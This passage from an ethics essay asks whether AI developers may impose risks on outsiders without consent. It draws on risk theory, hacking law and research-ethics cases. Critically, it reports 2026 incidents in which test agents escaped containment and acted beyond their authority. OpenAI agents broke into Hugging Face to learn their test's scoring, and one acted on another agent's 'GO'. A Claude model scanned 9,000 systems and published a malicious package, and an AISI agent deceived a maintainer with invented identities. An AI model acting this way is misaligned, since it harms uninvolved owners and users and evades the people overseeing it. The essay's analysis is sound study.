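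OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and repeated that it might hold back. Neither company's published reply addressed the charge about profit, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report included no response to it from executives. Amodei has accepted part of the critics' case, writing in September that the industry must improve its models more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026).

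The accounts of two dozen anonymous sources weaken the argument from knowledge, because they show that people with inside knowledge disagree about whether the work is safe, and executives have the authority to settle the disagreement. Under OpenAI's framework, an employee can report a suspected breach of the rules and ask for a summary of test results, but can't block a decision. Two dozen sources don't show what most employees think, however, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

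One proposal is to keep the most powerful models inside the companies permanently. This would prevent misuse by customers, but it would bypass the checks that developers apply before a release. The prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal model. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

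## The view that those exposed must agree

If a developer has no standing to decide for outsiders, the obvious alternative is to ask them. On this view, everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and only the person at risk can waive it. A researcher who wants to expose someone to radiation in an experiment needs that person's agreement, however useful the results might be. A developer whose test might reach strangers' servers seems to need the strangers' agreement too, but it doesn't know whom to ask.

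### Boundaries and permission

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pictured a line around each person that other people's actions can cross. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose theory Nozick took up, held that natural rights determine where this line is. Nozick wrote, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." However, Locke thought nobody can permit another person to kill them, because nobody has a right to commit suicide. Nozick held that a person may let others do anything to him, unless he has already taken on an obligation to a third party. Asking first also lets the person negotiate the terms, whereas someone who crosses the line and pays afterwards never has to negotiate.

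Nozick asked why a society should ever permit a boundary crossing without prior consent, but he did not conclude that every crossing needs it. He granted that acts that merely risk a crossing are a serious problem for a theory of natural rights. *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University project description, traces his difficulty to the assumptions that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself.

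In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) rejected both assumptions and defended what he called the *Risk Thesis*, the claim that we have a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. He had mainly death and physical injury in mind, so applying the thesis to a copied database requires a broader notion of harm that includes losses of property and privacy.

An agent that enters a company's server without permission crosses the owner's boundary even if it damages nothing, so we can condemn the break-in without appealing to a right against risk. That right matters for judging the developer's decision to start the test, when the agent had not entered any server and might never do so. It also matters for the thousands of owners whose systems Anthropic's research model scanned but never got into.

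### What is wrong with a risk that comes to nothing

Smith (2024) gives a case of pure risk in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, the chamber turns out to be empty, and the stranger never finds out. Almost everyone would say that the stranger has a complaint. No amount of enjoyment could justify the act, a bystander would be justified in using force to stop it, and the state would be justified in punishing it. Yet the stranger wakes up as healthy as before, so it isn't obvious what the man took from him.

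John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, answers that the stranger lost options. Someone who sets traps where another person might walk limits that person's freedom even if she takes a different path, and Oberdiek thinks that imposing a risk does the same. He says it damages her "normative life", which can be worse without her feeling anything. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objected that this is a metaphor, since in some cases of pure risk the victim has as many choices as before. The objection has some force for the 2026 tests, because a company whose server withstood a scan had the same options afterward as before.

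Another answer is that the stranger lost security. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is risk a harm?*, considers a driver racing down a street where children play, a doctor operating while drunk and a pilot short of sleep. She argues that even when nothing goes wrong, exposure to risk is itself a harm because it lowers a person's welfare. She calls this a "risk harm", as distinct from the "outcome harm" that may follow.

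Stephen Perry, another legal theorist, argued that risks are not harms. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) sets out his argument. Suppose that a quarter of the men who breathe a certain dose of a toxin at work develop a severe lung disease. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the bodily traits that let the toxin cause the disease or lacks them. The 25 per cent figure then describes the group and our ignorance about its members, rather than a risk that each worker bears. A worker without the traits was never going to fall ill, so the apparent risk did nothing to him that could count as a harm.

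Perry's argument closely fits the scan of 9,000 targets. The model broke into one application. Most of the other systems presumably had no weakness it could have used, so it is hard to say what their owners lost.

But Perry did not think this makes pure risks innocent. He argued that people's primary interest in not suffering harm is important enough to give them a further interest in that interest being secure, which rights can also protect. This seems merely to relocate Finkelstein's point about security, but it removes the need to show that every exposed person is worse off. Property law similarly requires permission to walk across a stranger's garden, even if the walker leaves no trace.

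A third account could start from Steigleder's idea, taken from Immanuel Kant, that each person's dignity strictly limits what others may do. A tester that treats strangers' systems as acceptable losses treats the owners as available for its own purposes, even if no loss occurs. This explains the complaint against the man with the revolver better than the appeal to lost options does. The account also fits AISI, which knowingly gave its agents internet access and judged the risk acceptable. It fits Anthropic less well, because the company believed that its test machines were offline, and carelessness with other people's safety, though a fault, is different from deciding to use those people.

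*Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* (Rowe, 2021) discusses the principle that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The dispute matters because, if risks are not harms, defenders of the right have to give up this principle or find some other way in which a pure risk is bad for the person exposed.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work shaped most of this debate, left more room for doubt. In "Imposing Risks" she described turning on her stove and, by a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She claimed that it was permissible to turn on the stove and also that she ought not to have caused the death. These claims are hard to reconcile, since she caused the death by turning on the stove. But if actual results settle what people ought to have done, the owners of the servers that withstood the scan have little to complain about. McCarthy assumes instead that only the expected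 results count. On that assumption, the developer's decision was right or wrong when it started the test, and a wrong decision isn't excused even if, by luck, no harm resulted.

### The paralysis objection

Even if pure risks can wrong people, a right against them may forbid far too much. The objection runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right that others not impose any risk of harm on them without their consent.
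2. It is always wrong to do what someone has a right that you not do.
3. Almost every ordinary act, such as driving or making toast, imposes some risk on people who have not consented.
4. So almost every ordinary act is wrong.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. Premise 3 is hard to deny, because even a toaster can start a fire that kills the neighbours, though the chance may be one in billions. Defenders of the right have therefore narrowed premise 1 or given up premise 2.

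Some narrowing looks principled because, as Steigleder points out, the people who impose risks also have rights, including a right to act freely. He concludes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of relevant harm *without sufficient reasons*, but also a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. A ban on all risk would violate the freedom of agents, just as a general permission would violate the claims of those they endanger. It remains hard to say where the limits are.

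### Counting only high risks

The simplest limit is a probability threshold. Thomson considered, and rejected, the idea that we have a right only against *high* risks, meaning those above the threshold. Making toast falls below it and ordinary Russian roulette above it.

It is not clear why a right against risk should apply only above a threshold. Nobody thinks that taking a pencil is too minor to infringe its owner's rights. Smith also shows that someone can deliberately endanger a stranger while keeping the risk below any threshold. Suppose the threshold is a risk of one in 500,000. A man picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a stranger's head. The risk is one in 600,000, so on the threshold view he infringes no right. Yet his enjoyment would not justify the act, and a bystander may still use force to stop him.

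A threshold also rewards people for spreading danger around. In McCarthy's example, Smith wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical without paying for safe disposal. (This is an invented Smith, not the philosopher.) If he tips it into a pond, his neighbour faces a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a risk of one in a million. With a threshold between those two figures, only the pond infringes anyone's right. Yet the river option leads to one expected death, against 0.00001 for the pond. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is

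1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

The scan of 9,000 targets has the same structure. If each owner faced a one in 9,000 chance of a break-in, a threshold of one in 1,000 would mean that starting the scan infringed nobody's right, even though a break-in somewhere was again about 63 per cent likely. Once the agent was entering a server, the probability for that owner was close to one, far above any such threshold. The threshold view therefore permits scanning but forbids breaking in.

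But that depends on treating the 9,000 owners alike. The company with the weak application was much more likely to be broken into than the others, and among companies with that weakness, the rate might have been close to 100 per cent. Perry's point about the workers is a practical problem here, because the developer can put an outsider above or below the threshold by choosing which group to count her in, and before a test it usually knows too little to choose well.

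### Overriding the right and paying for it

McCarthy keeps the right against all risk but gives up premise 2. Suppose you are on holiday, and I take a little of a drug you own because I suddenly need it to save my life. The drug was yours and I had no permission, so I infringed your right. Nearly everyone agrees that I was still allowed to take it, and that I owe you compensation. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that an infringement can be permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right it is.

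He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of ten units of harm, a 1 per cent chance of 100 units and the certainty of one unit are equal burdens. A small risk therefore needs very little benefit to justify it. A drive in the country is permissible, but speeding usually isn't unless someone needs to get to a hospital. In normal circumstances, no benefit justifies exposing a stranger to high levels of radiation.

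By this measure, a scan that checks which services a server offers infringes the owner's right but needs only a slight justification. Breaking in needs a much greater one, because the burden is larger and certain. The decision to start a test falls in between, and the justification it needs depends on the odds. The chemical example suggests which benefits to count. By using the river, the polluter gains the money he saves on safe disposal, and the benefits of his factory don't count. Likewise, the risk to outsiders should be weighed against what a developer gains by running a test with a route to the internet instead of without one. Anthropic thought there was no route, so it gained nothing. OpenAI gained the convenience of letting agents install their own tools.

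Smith thinks that this account makes rights too weak. If my neighbour's right gives way to my wish for toast rather than bread, it protects her very little. McCarthy replies that trivial infringements seem odd only to people who still half believe that rights are absolute, and that most of us don't take small risks to large numbers of people seriously enough. His reply seems good on this point, at least for AI tests, where a single run can affect thousands of systems.

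The Stockholm project objects that multiplying harm by probability ignores how the exposed person feels about risk. Two owners may face the same expected loss, but one who keeps other people's medical records may reasonably dread it far more. This is a good reason for wanting consent, because asking people is the most reliable way to find out how they feel. A developer who weighs the risk without asking lacks that information. McCarthy explains what would make a risk permissible without consent, but if the developer judges whether the good is great enough, the developer is again authorising itself to impose risk on outsiders.

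It would be strange if drivers had to compensate every pedestrian they passed, so McCarthy proposes the *Natural Lottery Rule*, under which whoever imposes a risk must pay for the harm if it happens and owes nothing otherwise. A guarantee of full payment leaves the exposed person no worse off whether or not the harm happens. The rule also means that nobody has to estimate probabilities.

Compensation can't always be guaranteed, because money can't compensate the dead and many people couldn't pay for the worst accident they might cause. If they may act only when payment is certain, they will have to give up driving, and the rule will again prohibit ordinary activity. If they may act anyway, the people they endanger bear a risk without the guaranteed compensation that was supposed to make up for it. *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* goes further and rejects the general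 claim that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate, partly because the person who infringes it is sometimes blameless. AI companies are richer than most drivers, but victims can't claim compensation unless they know they are victims.

### Risk as what would be normal

Smith's own solution is to redefine "high risk". He calls an outcome *abnormal* to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the act itself, and he proposes that we have a right that others not act in ways where harm to us would be too normal a result. If the man with 100,000 revolvers kills the stranger, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere and it was as normal for it to be in that chamber as in any other. If making toast kills the neighbour, the death does need one. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, there was something flammable beside the toaster, and the owner had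 gone out.

McCarthy had tried to distinguish playing Russian roulette on someone from making toast by intention, because the roulette player means to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken, so he plays roulette on his neighbour because a third party has offered him toast for doing it. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than if he had meant to impose the risk. This matters for developers, who can truthfully say that they never wanted strangers to come to harm.

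This proposal also applies to the river case. If the poison might reach anyone downstream without anything unusual happening, then each of the million people is at high risk in Smith's sense, and the river is far worse than the pond. But if a high fence and a ban on trespassing keep people from the water, an injury would need explaining, and pouring the chemical in may infringe nobody's right. Smith accepts that this could hold even when the chance of some injury is as high as before, which many readers will find hard to accept. He mentions that one could combine the two tests and recognise a right against risks that are high in either sense.

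Of the three replies, this one draws the most natural line between scanning and breaking in. A server's owner would look for an unusual fault if the server collapsed because someone had checked which services it offered, but would need no further explanation if a skilled attacker got in and copied its data. But a scan by an agent looking for a way in belongs with the break-in, because entry is one of its normal results. All 9,000 owners in Anthropic's third incident would then count as being at high risk, or at least those whose systems might ordinarily have had a weakness.

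The decision to start a test is harder to classify. A sealed test environment is like the fence by the river, and an escape from it ordinarily needs explaining. OpenAI could have made this argument in early May. By the time it resumed its cyber evaluations in July, agents had already got out, so another escape would have needed much less explanation. Anthropic's case depends on how the act is described. "Running a hacking test on an isolated machine" doesn't normally lead to a break-in at a stranger's company, but "running a hacking test on a machine with internet access" may well. Smith concedes that a complete theory needs a principled way to decide how much the description should include. Without one, a careless developer can cite its own false belief as evidence that the risk was low.

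### One refusal among thousands

All of these replies reduce the number of acts that need consent, but the developer still has to ask for it before the remaining acts. McCarthy holds that even someone whose infringement is justified ought to *seek* consent first, though not necessarily obtain it, unless asking would be unduly onerous. He argues that it often is, because the person imposing the risk may not know who will bear it and because small risks often fall on very large numbers of people.

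Both apply to tests that might reach the internet. Even if Anthropic had had a list of the 9,000 targets in advance, it would almost certainly have failed to get every owner's agreement. If each owner independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 8,000 (0.999 to the power of 9,000). With only three owners, it would be 99.7 per cent.

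Negotiating payment makes this worse. Suppose a test is worth $9 million to the developer and each owner would be content with $100. Paying the whole group would cost $900,000, so everyone could gain from a deal. But the developer needs every signature, and any owner who realises this can hold out for a large part of the remaining $8.1 million. If a few hundred try it, the test doesn't happen. A competitor that owned a server could also withhold consent just to slow the developer down.

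A server owner who refuses also decides for owners who would have agreed. They may want the test to go ahead because its results could protect them from criminals. Her right covers her own server, and it is odd that it should let her stop research that everyone else on the list supports.

A single server owner can veto a test only because the developer can't run it while keeping its agents away from her server. If it could, her refusal would protect her and leave others free to accept. But a developer that could reliably keep agents off one server could presumably keep them off all the others, and would then hardly need anyone's consent. A defender of consent can therefore say that the veto restricts poorly contained tests most, as it should. Unlike driving, which can't be done without endangering pedestrians, most hacking exercises can run on disconnected machines. This answer is fairly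 convincing for tests with a live connection, but less so for a sealed test with a small remaining chance of escape, which a right against *all* risk would still let a single stranger forbid.

Giving the right to the group instead of its members would prevent any one member from vetoing a test. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie considered group rights as a remedy for thinly spread risks, but as the Stockholm project points out, they are hard to reconcile with theories that start from individuals. If 5,000 of the 9,000 owners vote for a test, the other 4,000 bear a risk they refused, and whatever authority the vote has over them can't come from their consent. A developer could also ask fewer people by approaching only the operators of large services, such as PyPI or GitHub. This would be practical, but it would give outsiders a say only if an operator is entitled to agree on behalf of its users.

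## What counts as agreement on shared networks

A developer might, for example, ask the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, for permission. Whether the foundation's agreement could also cover a programmer who installs a package that same day depends on what makes consent valid.

*Valid consent* is agreement to a stated act, given freely and with the relevant information by a person entitled to give it. If the act goes on for days, the person should also be able to withdraw. *When Consent Doesn't Work* (Hyams, 2011) describes consent as an act that changes people's rights. For example, a patient who says "Yes, go ahead" gives a doctor the right to use a needle on them. Silence can also count, as when the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks. Privately approving of the proposal doesn't count, because a feeling isn't an act.

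### Five tests and four parties

People can give permission only for things they have the right to decide. A cloud host such as Modal owns or controls its machines, so it may let someone attack the software that isolates its customers from one another. A customer may let someone attack the application it controls in its own workspace, within the host's rules. PyPI's operator may accept a test package into the registry, but it has no right to decide what runs on the computers of people who install it. Similarly, a volunteer who maintains an open-source project may accept a change to the project's code but can't agree to a break-in at a company that uses it.

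To meet the information test, Hyams holds, a person must at least know that her act counts as consent and what she is consenting to, unless her ignorance is her own fault. Philosophers disagree about how much more she must be told. Hyams describes a company that sells maize seed without telling farmers that the seed will ruin their soil within five years. The company told no lie, but it is doubtful that the farmers agreed to lose their land. A host that agreed in June 2026 to take part in a "sandboxed" OpenAI test would have been in much the same position as the farmers if nobody had mentioned that agents had already reached the internet.

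Customers usually know even less, because they agree by clicking a button. Obar and Gelb, of York University in Canada, argue that meaningful consent needs more than static text behind such a button. An earlier experiment by Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch supports them. They asked 543 students to join an invented social network, and 74 per cent skipped its privacy policy. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child, and 98 per cent missed that clause or didn't object to it. Customers would be no more likely to notice a clause deep in a hosting contract that made them bear the risk of AI tests. PyPI's operator and an experienced maintainer could understand a proper explanation, but the UK AI Security Institute's agent gave the maintainer it approached invented identities instead, so his approval of the code would not have counted as consent.

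Freedom is harder to judge. Nearly everyone accepts that a threat can make consent ineffective. Hyams also describes someone who pushes you down a hole and then offers you a rope for a million pounds. Philosophers dispute whether a shortage of good alternatives can make consent ineffective when nobody has done anything wrong. A large host can refuse a developer's request, but its customers have to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere, and if all the big hosts accepted AI tests, those customers would have nowhere else to go. PyPI's users already have few practical alternatives. Volunteers can leave a project, but those who feel responsible for it often stay. In the XZ Utils affair, discovered in 2024, accounts that were probably fake pressed the tired maintainer of a compression tool to share control, and the person he let in later added a backdoor.

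Consent also has a scope. When Modal's customer put an application online without a login, it invited visitors to use the application, but not to take over the workspace and launch attacks from it. PyPI lets anyone publish software but forbids malware, and it has a separate site, TestPyPI, where people can practise publishing without affecting the real registry. Maintainers expect bad patches, including hopeless ones from beginners, but they haven't agreed to sabotage.

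Although people often make binding promises, agreement to a continuing risk should include the ability to withdraw, because the risk can grow after someone has accepted it and only the tester may know. Withdrawal can also be slow or incomplete in practice. A host can cut off a connection within minutes of noticing a problem, but its customer may have to wait for the host to notice. PyPI took about an hour to remove Claude's malicious package, and by then 15 systems had run it. An agent whose patch is rejected by a maintainer can come back under another name.

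Withdrawing agreement also requires having someone to contact. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In the days before that disclosure, Hugging Face had nobody it could tell to stop the attack.

### Whether a host can agree for its users

American courts have dealt with similar questions about buildings. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), a hotel clerk let the police into a guest's room, and the Supreme Court held that the clerk couldn't waive the right at stake because it belonged to the guest. The hotel owned the room, just as Modal controls the machines that run its customers' workspaces, but that doesn't give either host a right over everything a customer keeps there.

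A user's permission may not be enough. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let a company called Power into their Facebook accounts, but Facebook had told Power to stay out. A federal appeals court ruled that the users' permission did not override Facebook's refusal, just as a bank can throw out someone who arrives with a shotgun, even if a friend has lent him the key to her safe-deposit box. On a shared service, a tester may therefore need the host's agreement to use its machines and the user's agreement to access the data on them.

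The strongest argument for letting hosts agree on their customers' behalf is that they already accept some risks for them. Hosts hire security testers who may come across customers' files, and few people think they should ask each customer first. This seems reasonable because the testers are working to give customers the secure service they want, whereas an AI developer measuring its own model is working for itself. Under European data protection law, a company that only processes personal data for a customer must follow that customer's documented instructions, so a host in that role can't decide on its own to offer the data for an experiment.

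Research on a rented server can also put people other than the customer at risk. A hospital, for example, might rent the server to store patient records. Its managers can accept the risk of downtime, but they have much less right to accept the risk of exposing a patient's diagnosis. A host could reduce the problem by offering machines that hold only invented data, so that no absent person would need to agree.

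### How security testers get permission

Breaking into computers with permission is an ordinary job, called *penetration testing*. The testers agree on written "rules of engagement" beforehand. A 2008 guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes these as giving a team authority for defined activities, so that it needn't ask again at each step. A typical agreement contains:

- written authorisation from someone with authority over the systems
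- the addresses that the testers may attack, and any they must leave alone
- the dates, the hours and the permitted methods
- contacts on both sides, including someone who can stop the test, and instructions for what to do if testers find sensitive data or cause damage.

If a client rents its servers, the testers must also follow the cloud company's rules. Amazon lets customers test many of their own rented services without asking first. Microsoft permits similar tests but forbids testers from accessing other customers' data.

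Permission can still come from someone without the authority to give it. In September 2019, two testers from the company Coalfire entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them to try to break in, and they had a signed document authorising it. The sheriff arrested and jailed them anyway, on the ground that the building belonged to the county and the state had no right to authorise a break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges months later.

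Anthropic's exercise named a target that was supposed to be fictional. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a guide written by practitioners, tells testers to verify before attacking that the client owns the listed addresses. That check would probably have exposed the clash between the invented company's name and a real company's web address. In OpenAI's case, the agents picked Hugging Face during the run, so no list written beforehand could have named it. The equivalent protection would be a technical limit that lets agents reach only the listed addresses.

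Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, a standing invitation for anyone to look for flaws in their systems. These policies usually name the systems covered and forbid copying other people's data. They show that researchers can get permission from strangers on a large scale, provided the system's owner writes the terms.

### Open doors, leaked passwords and terms of use

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if a person isn't entitled to control it and doesn't have consent from someone who is. Someone who leaks a password by mistake hasn't given that consent. The Hugging Face user who left a credential in a public dataset, for example, didn't know it would let anyone in.

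The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids intentional access to a computer "without authorization" or in excess of it, but leaves authorisation itself undefined. Judges have had to work out what openness implies:

- In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that collecting web pages anyone could view probably did not count as access without authorisation. An agent that reads a public page is in the same position, but one that makes the server run its commands isn't.
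- In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database for money. He had a valid login, so he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, whatever his motive. The question was whether the gate to that part of the system was up or down. The court left open whether written terms alone could lower a gate.

Breaking a website's terms of use may therefore not be a crime in the United States, but keeping to them doesn't necessarily give a tester permission to experiment. Terms of use set out what an ordinary visitor may do, and operators don't write them in response to a particular test. PyPI's case falls between the two, because the registry let anyone publish a package, but the owners of the 15 systems could complain about the code that then ran on their machines.

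The closest legal precedent comes from an older experiment. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to show how weak network security was. He meant it to spread quietly and do no damage, but he misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late. Morris argued on appeal that he had been allowed to use some of the computers. The court rejected this argument in 1991 because he had exploited holes in their mail and lookup programs to gain access, rather than using the programs for anything like their intended function. It also held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

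Morris wanted his program to enter other people's machines, but nobody has shown that any employee of OpenAI or Anthropic wanted that. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because the offence lies in *knowingly* hacking a site. Britain's basic offence also requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. An agent's written reasoning may show something like that knowledge, but a court can't convict an agent. So a break-in can fail every test of consent without anyone having committed this offence.

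In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, even if it was unauthorised. To qualify, people must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must try to avoid harming anyone, and must use what they learn mainly to make that class of devices or services, or its users, safer. The attack on Hugging Face fits this definition poorly, since the agents went there to learn how their own test was scored. OpenAI could argue that its overall purpose was safety research, but the definition concerns the purpose of accessing the particular computer. The policy only guides federal prosecutors. It doesn't prevent state prosecutions or private lawsuits, and it doesn't replace the owner's consent.

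### The agent that waited for "GO"

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in OpenAI's July test had developed their own conventions about permission, with names such as HOLD, VETO and STOP. These helped hundreds of agents avoid disrupting one another's work, but they only settled which agent could act, and Hugging Face had no part in them.

OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems. It reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and that its task concerned a different target. Then another agent posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as the authorisation it lacked and went ahead.

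The "GO" could not authorise anything, because the agent that sent it had no right over Hugging Face's servers. Under an old maxim of property law, nobody can give what they don't have. If a thief sells you a bicycle, you don't own it, even if he writes you a receipt. The deadline made matters worse by leaving little time to check who had sent the message.

The same reasoning would apply if an OpenAI manager had typed "GO" instead. The manager could have authorised the agent to use OpenAI's computers and, unlike another agent, would have had the right to give it orders. But the manager would have had no more authority over Hugging Face's servers than the agent did. A developer's instructions can determine what a model is supposed to do, but not whether an outsider has agreed to it.

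In another exchange, an agent suggested sending a dataset's owner one polite email to ask for access, and invited the others to reply "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed it, objecting that the email would go out through infrastructure they had exploited and would amount to manipulation. The objection was fair, but the swarm had still considered asking the owner and decided against it while the attack on the owner's host continued. Other agents refused to take part at all, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

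OpenAI says it is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help with a message like "GO". It won't be enough if the model treats its developer's instructions as permission from everyone else, or if the developer has told it something false, as Anthropic did when it said the test was a simulation.

### Whom research ethics protects

In the United States, the main rules for experiments on people are the *Common Rule*, which covers human-subjects research that participating federal agencies conduct or fund. An ethics board must review most of the riskier studies in advance. Researchers must normally tell participants the purpose, the procedures and the foreseeable risks, and participants may leave at any time without penalty. A board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study couldn't practicably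 be done without the waiver.

The rule leaves out most of the outsiders in the 2026 cases for two reasons. First, it generally doesn't cover private companies that pay for their own research, though other rules may apply, such as those for drug trials. Second, it protects human subjects, who are, roughly, living people about whom a researcher gathers information by interacting with them or using their identifiable private data. Anthropic was gathering information about Claude, so the owner of a hacked database was exposed to the experiment without being its subject. Even a federally funded laboratory might therefore not have needed an ethics board's approval.

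Facebook's January 2012 experiment shows how little the Common Rule requires of private firms. For a week, the company changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds to test whether emotions spread between users. The published paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. The journalist Kashmir Hill then discovered that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. The journal, *PNAS*, printed an expression of concern but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

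The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, deals with computer research more directly. It notes that a network study can hurt many people even if the researchers never talk to anyone. It advises researchers to consider whether a study could harm humans, not only whether it has human subjects. It also advises them to identify everyone with a stake, including network owners and users, and to respect people who aren't the targets of the research but are affected by it. Modal's customer fits that last description well. However, the report is only advice, and a company can ignore it.

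Medical researchers use the word *bystanders* for people outside a study whom it puts at risk. In 2017 an expert panel advised against deliberately infecting volunteers with the Zika virus for the time being, partly because volunteers might infect sexual partners or harm a pregnancy. The volunteers couldn't consent to those risks on other people's behalf. The panel said such a trial could be acceptable later if researchers could keep the danger to others low, and scientists have since run one under tight controls. The panel's standard is more demanding than any that OpenAI or Anthropic had to meet, though it doesn't give each bystander a veto.

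### Flawed patches for Linux

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip weaknesses into Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. In August 2020 they used invented names to email small patches to the volunteers and company employees who maintain the kernel, the core of Linux. Each patch appeared to fix a minor bug but would have added the last condition needed for a serious one. They called these patches "hypocrite commits". If a maintainer approved one by email, they planned to reveal the flaw at once and supply a correct patch, so the bad code would never reach users.

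The flawed patches never entered the kernel. Wu and Lu hadn't asked the university's ethics board beforehand because they didn't think they were studying people, and the board later reviewed the project and agreed that it was not human research. The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, after another student from the same group sent in poor patches for a separate project, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university, writing, "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on."

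The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They said they couldn't have asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. Although the experiment's containment had worked, it left outsiders with a great deal of work. The maintainers no longer knew which of the university's earlier patches they could trust, so volunteers re-examined 435 of them. They found that 349 were correct, 39 needed repair, and the rest no longer mattered. None of the 39 was known to be deliberate sabotage.

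### AI comments on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum with several million members. People post an opinion there and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months from November 2024, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments without telling the forum. Some replies were generic. For others, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, so that the argument could be tailored to them. Accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones.

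The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. In 2024 the university's ethics committee had called the plan exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. But the advice wasn't binding, and the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Their instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, which the model couldn't check.

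When the researchers told the moderators about the experiment in spring 2025, the moderators complained to the university and informed the forum's members. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team eventually decided not to publish. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using arguments from the same forum without experimenting on its members.

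Both teams had a serious reason for not asking, since a maintainer or a Reddit user who knows about the experiment will behave differently. That reason doesn't apply to most hacking tests by AI developers. They are measuring the model, so they can get the server owner's agreement without telling the model. When a test also depends on how staff react, penetration testers tell a senior manager but not the security staff. That would work for a company such as Hugging Face, but less well for Linux, because many maintainers have no common employer who could agree for them.

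### Whether the public has accepted the risk

These cases all concern identifiable people or organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes the race to build AI more capable than humans, makes a much broader complaint. Its campaign website *Do not accept*, launched in November 2026, imitates the terms and conditions of an online service. Visitors read that AI companies have signed them up for a list of terms, including "You accept that our AIs are already escaping our control". Each term is followed by a reminder that they don't have to accept it, and they can add their names to a public refusal. *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026) quotes MIRI's chief executive as saying that "the public never agreed to the risks".

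The campaign is plainly right that the public has not validly consented. Nobody asked the public, most people could not have described the risks, and there was no way to refuse. The campaign also claims that the companies therefore have no right to continue, but this follows only if such risks require everyone's consent. Few activities would meet that requirement. MIRI treats AI differently because of the size of the danger. The site warns that AI "will very likely kill everyone", which goes far beyond what a break-in at Hugging Face can establish.

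The forum user rcc supports the idea of a campaign but doubts that this one will persuade newcomers, because it never defines superintelligence and the video gives no argument that superintelligence would cause extinction. If so, some people may sign without understanding much. That would invalidate an agreement, but it matters less for a refusal, because not understanding a contract is a good reason not to sign it.

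The companies' defenders can reply that hundreds of millions of people use AI products and so have accepted what comes with them. This is an appeal to *tacit consent*, or agreement inferred from conduct. John Locke similarly argued that anyone who even travels on a country's roads tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume's answer, which Hyams recalls, was that a poor labourer with no foreign language and no savings can't freely choose to leave his country. Hume said we might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's rule because he doesn't jump into the sea.

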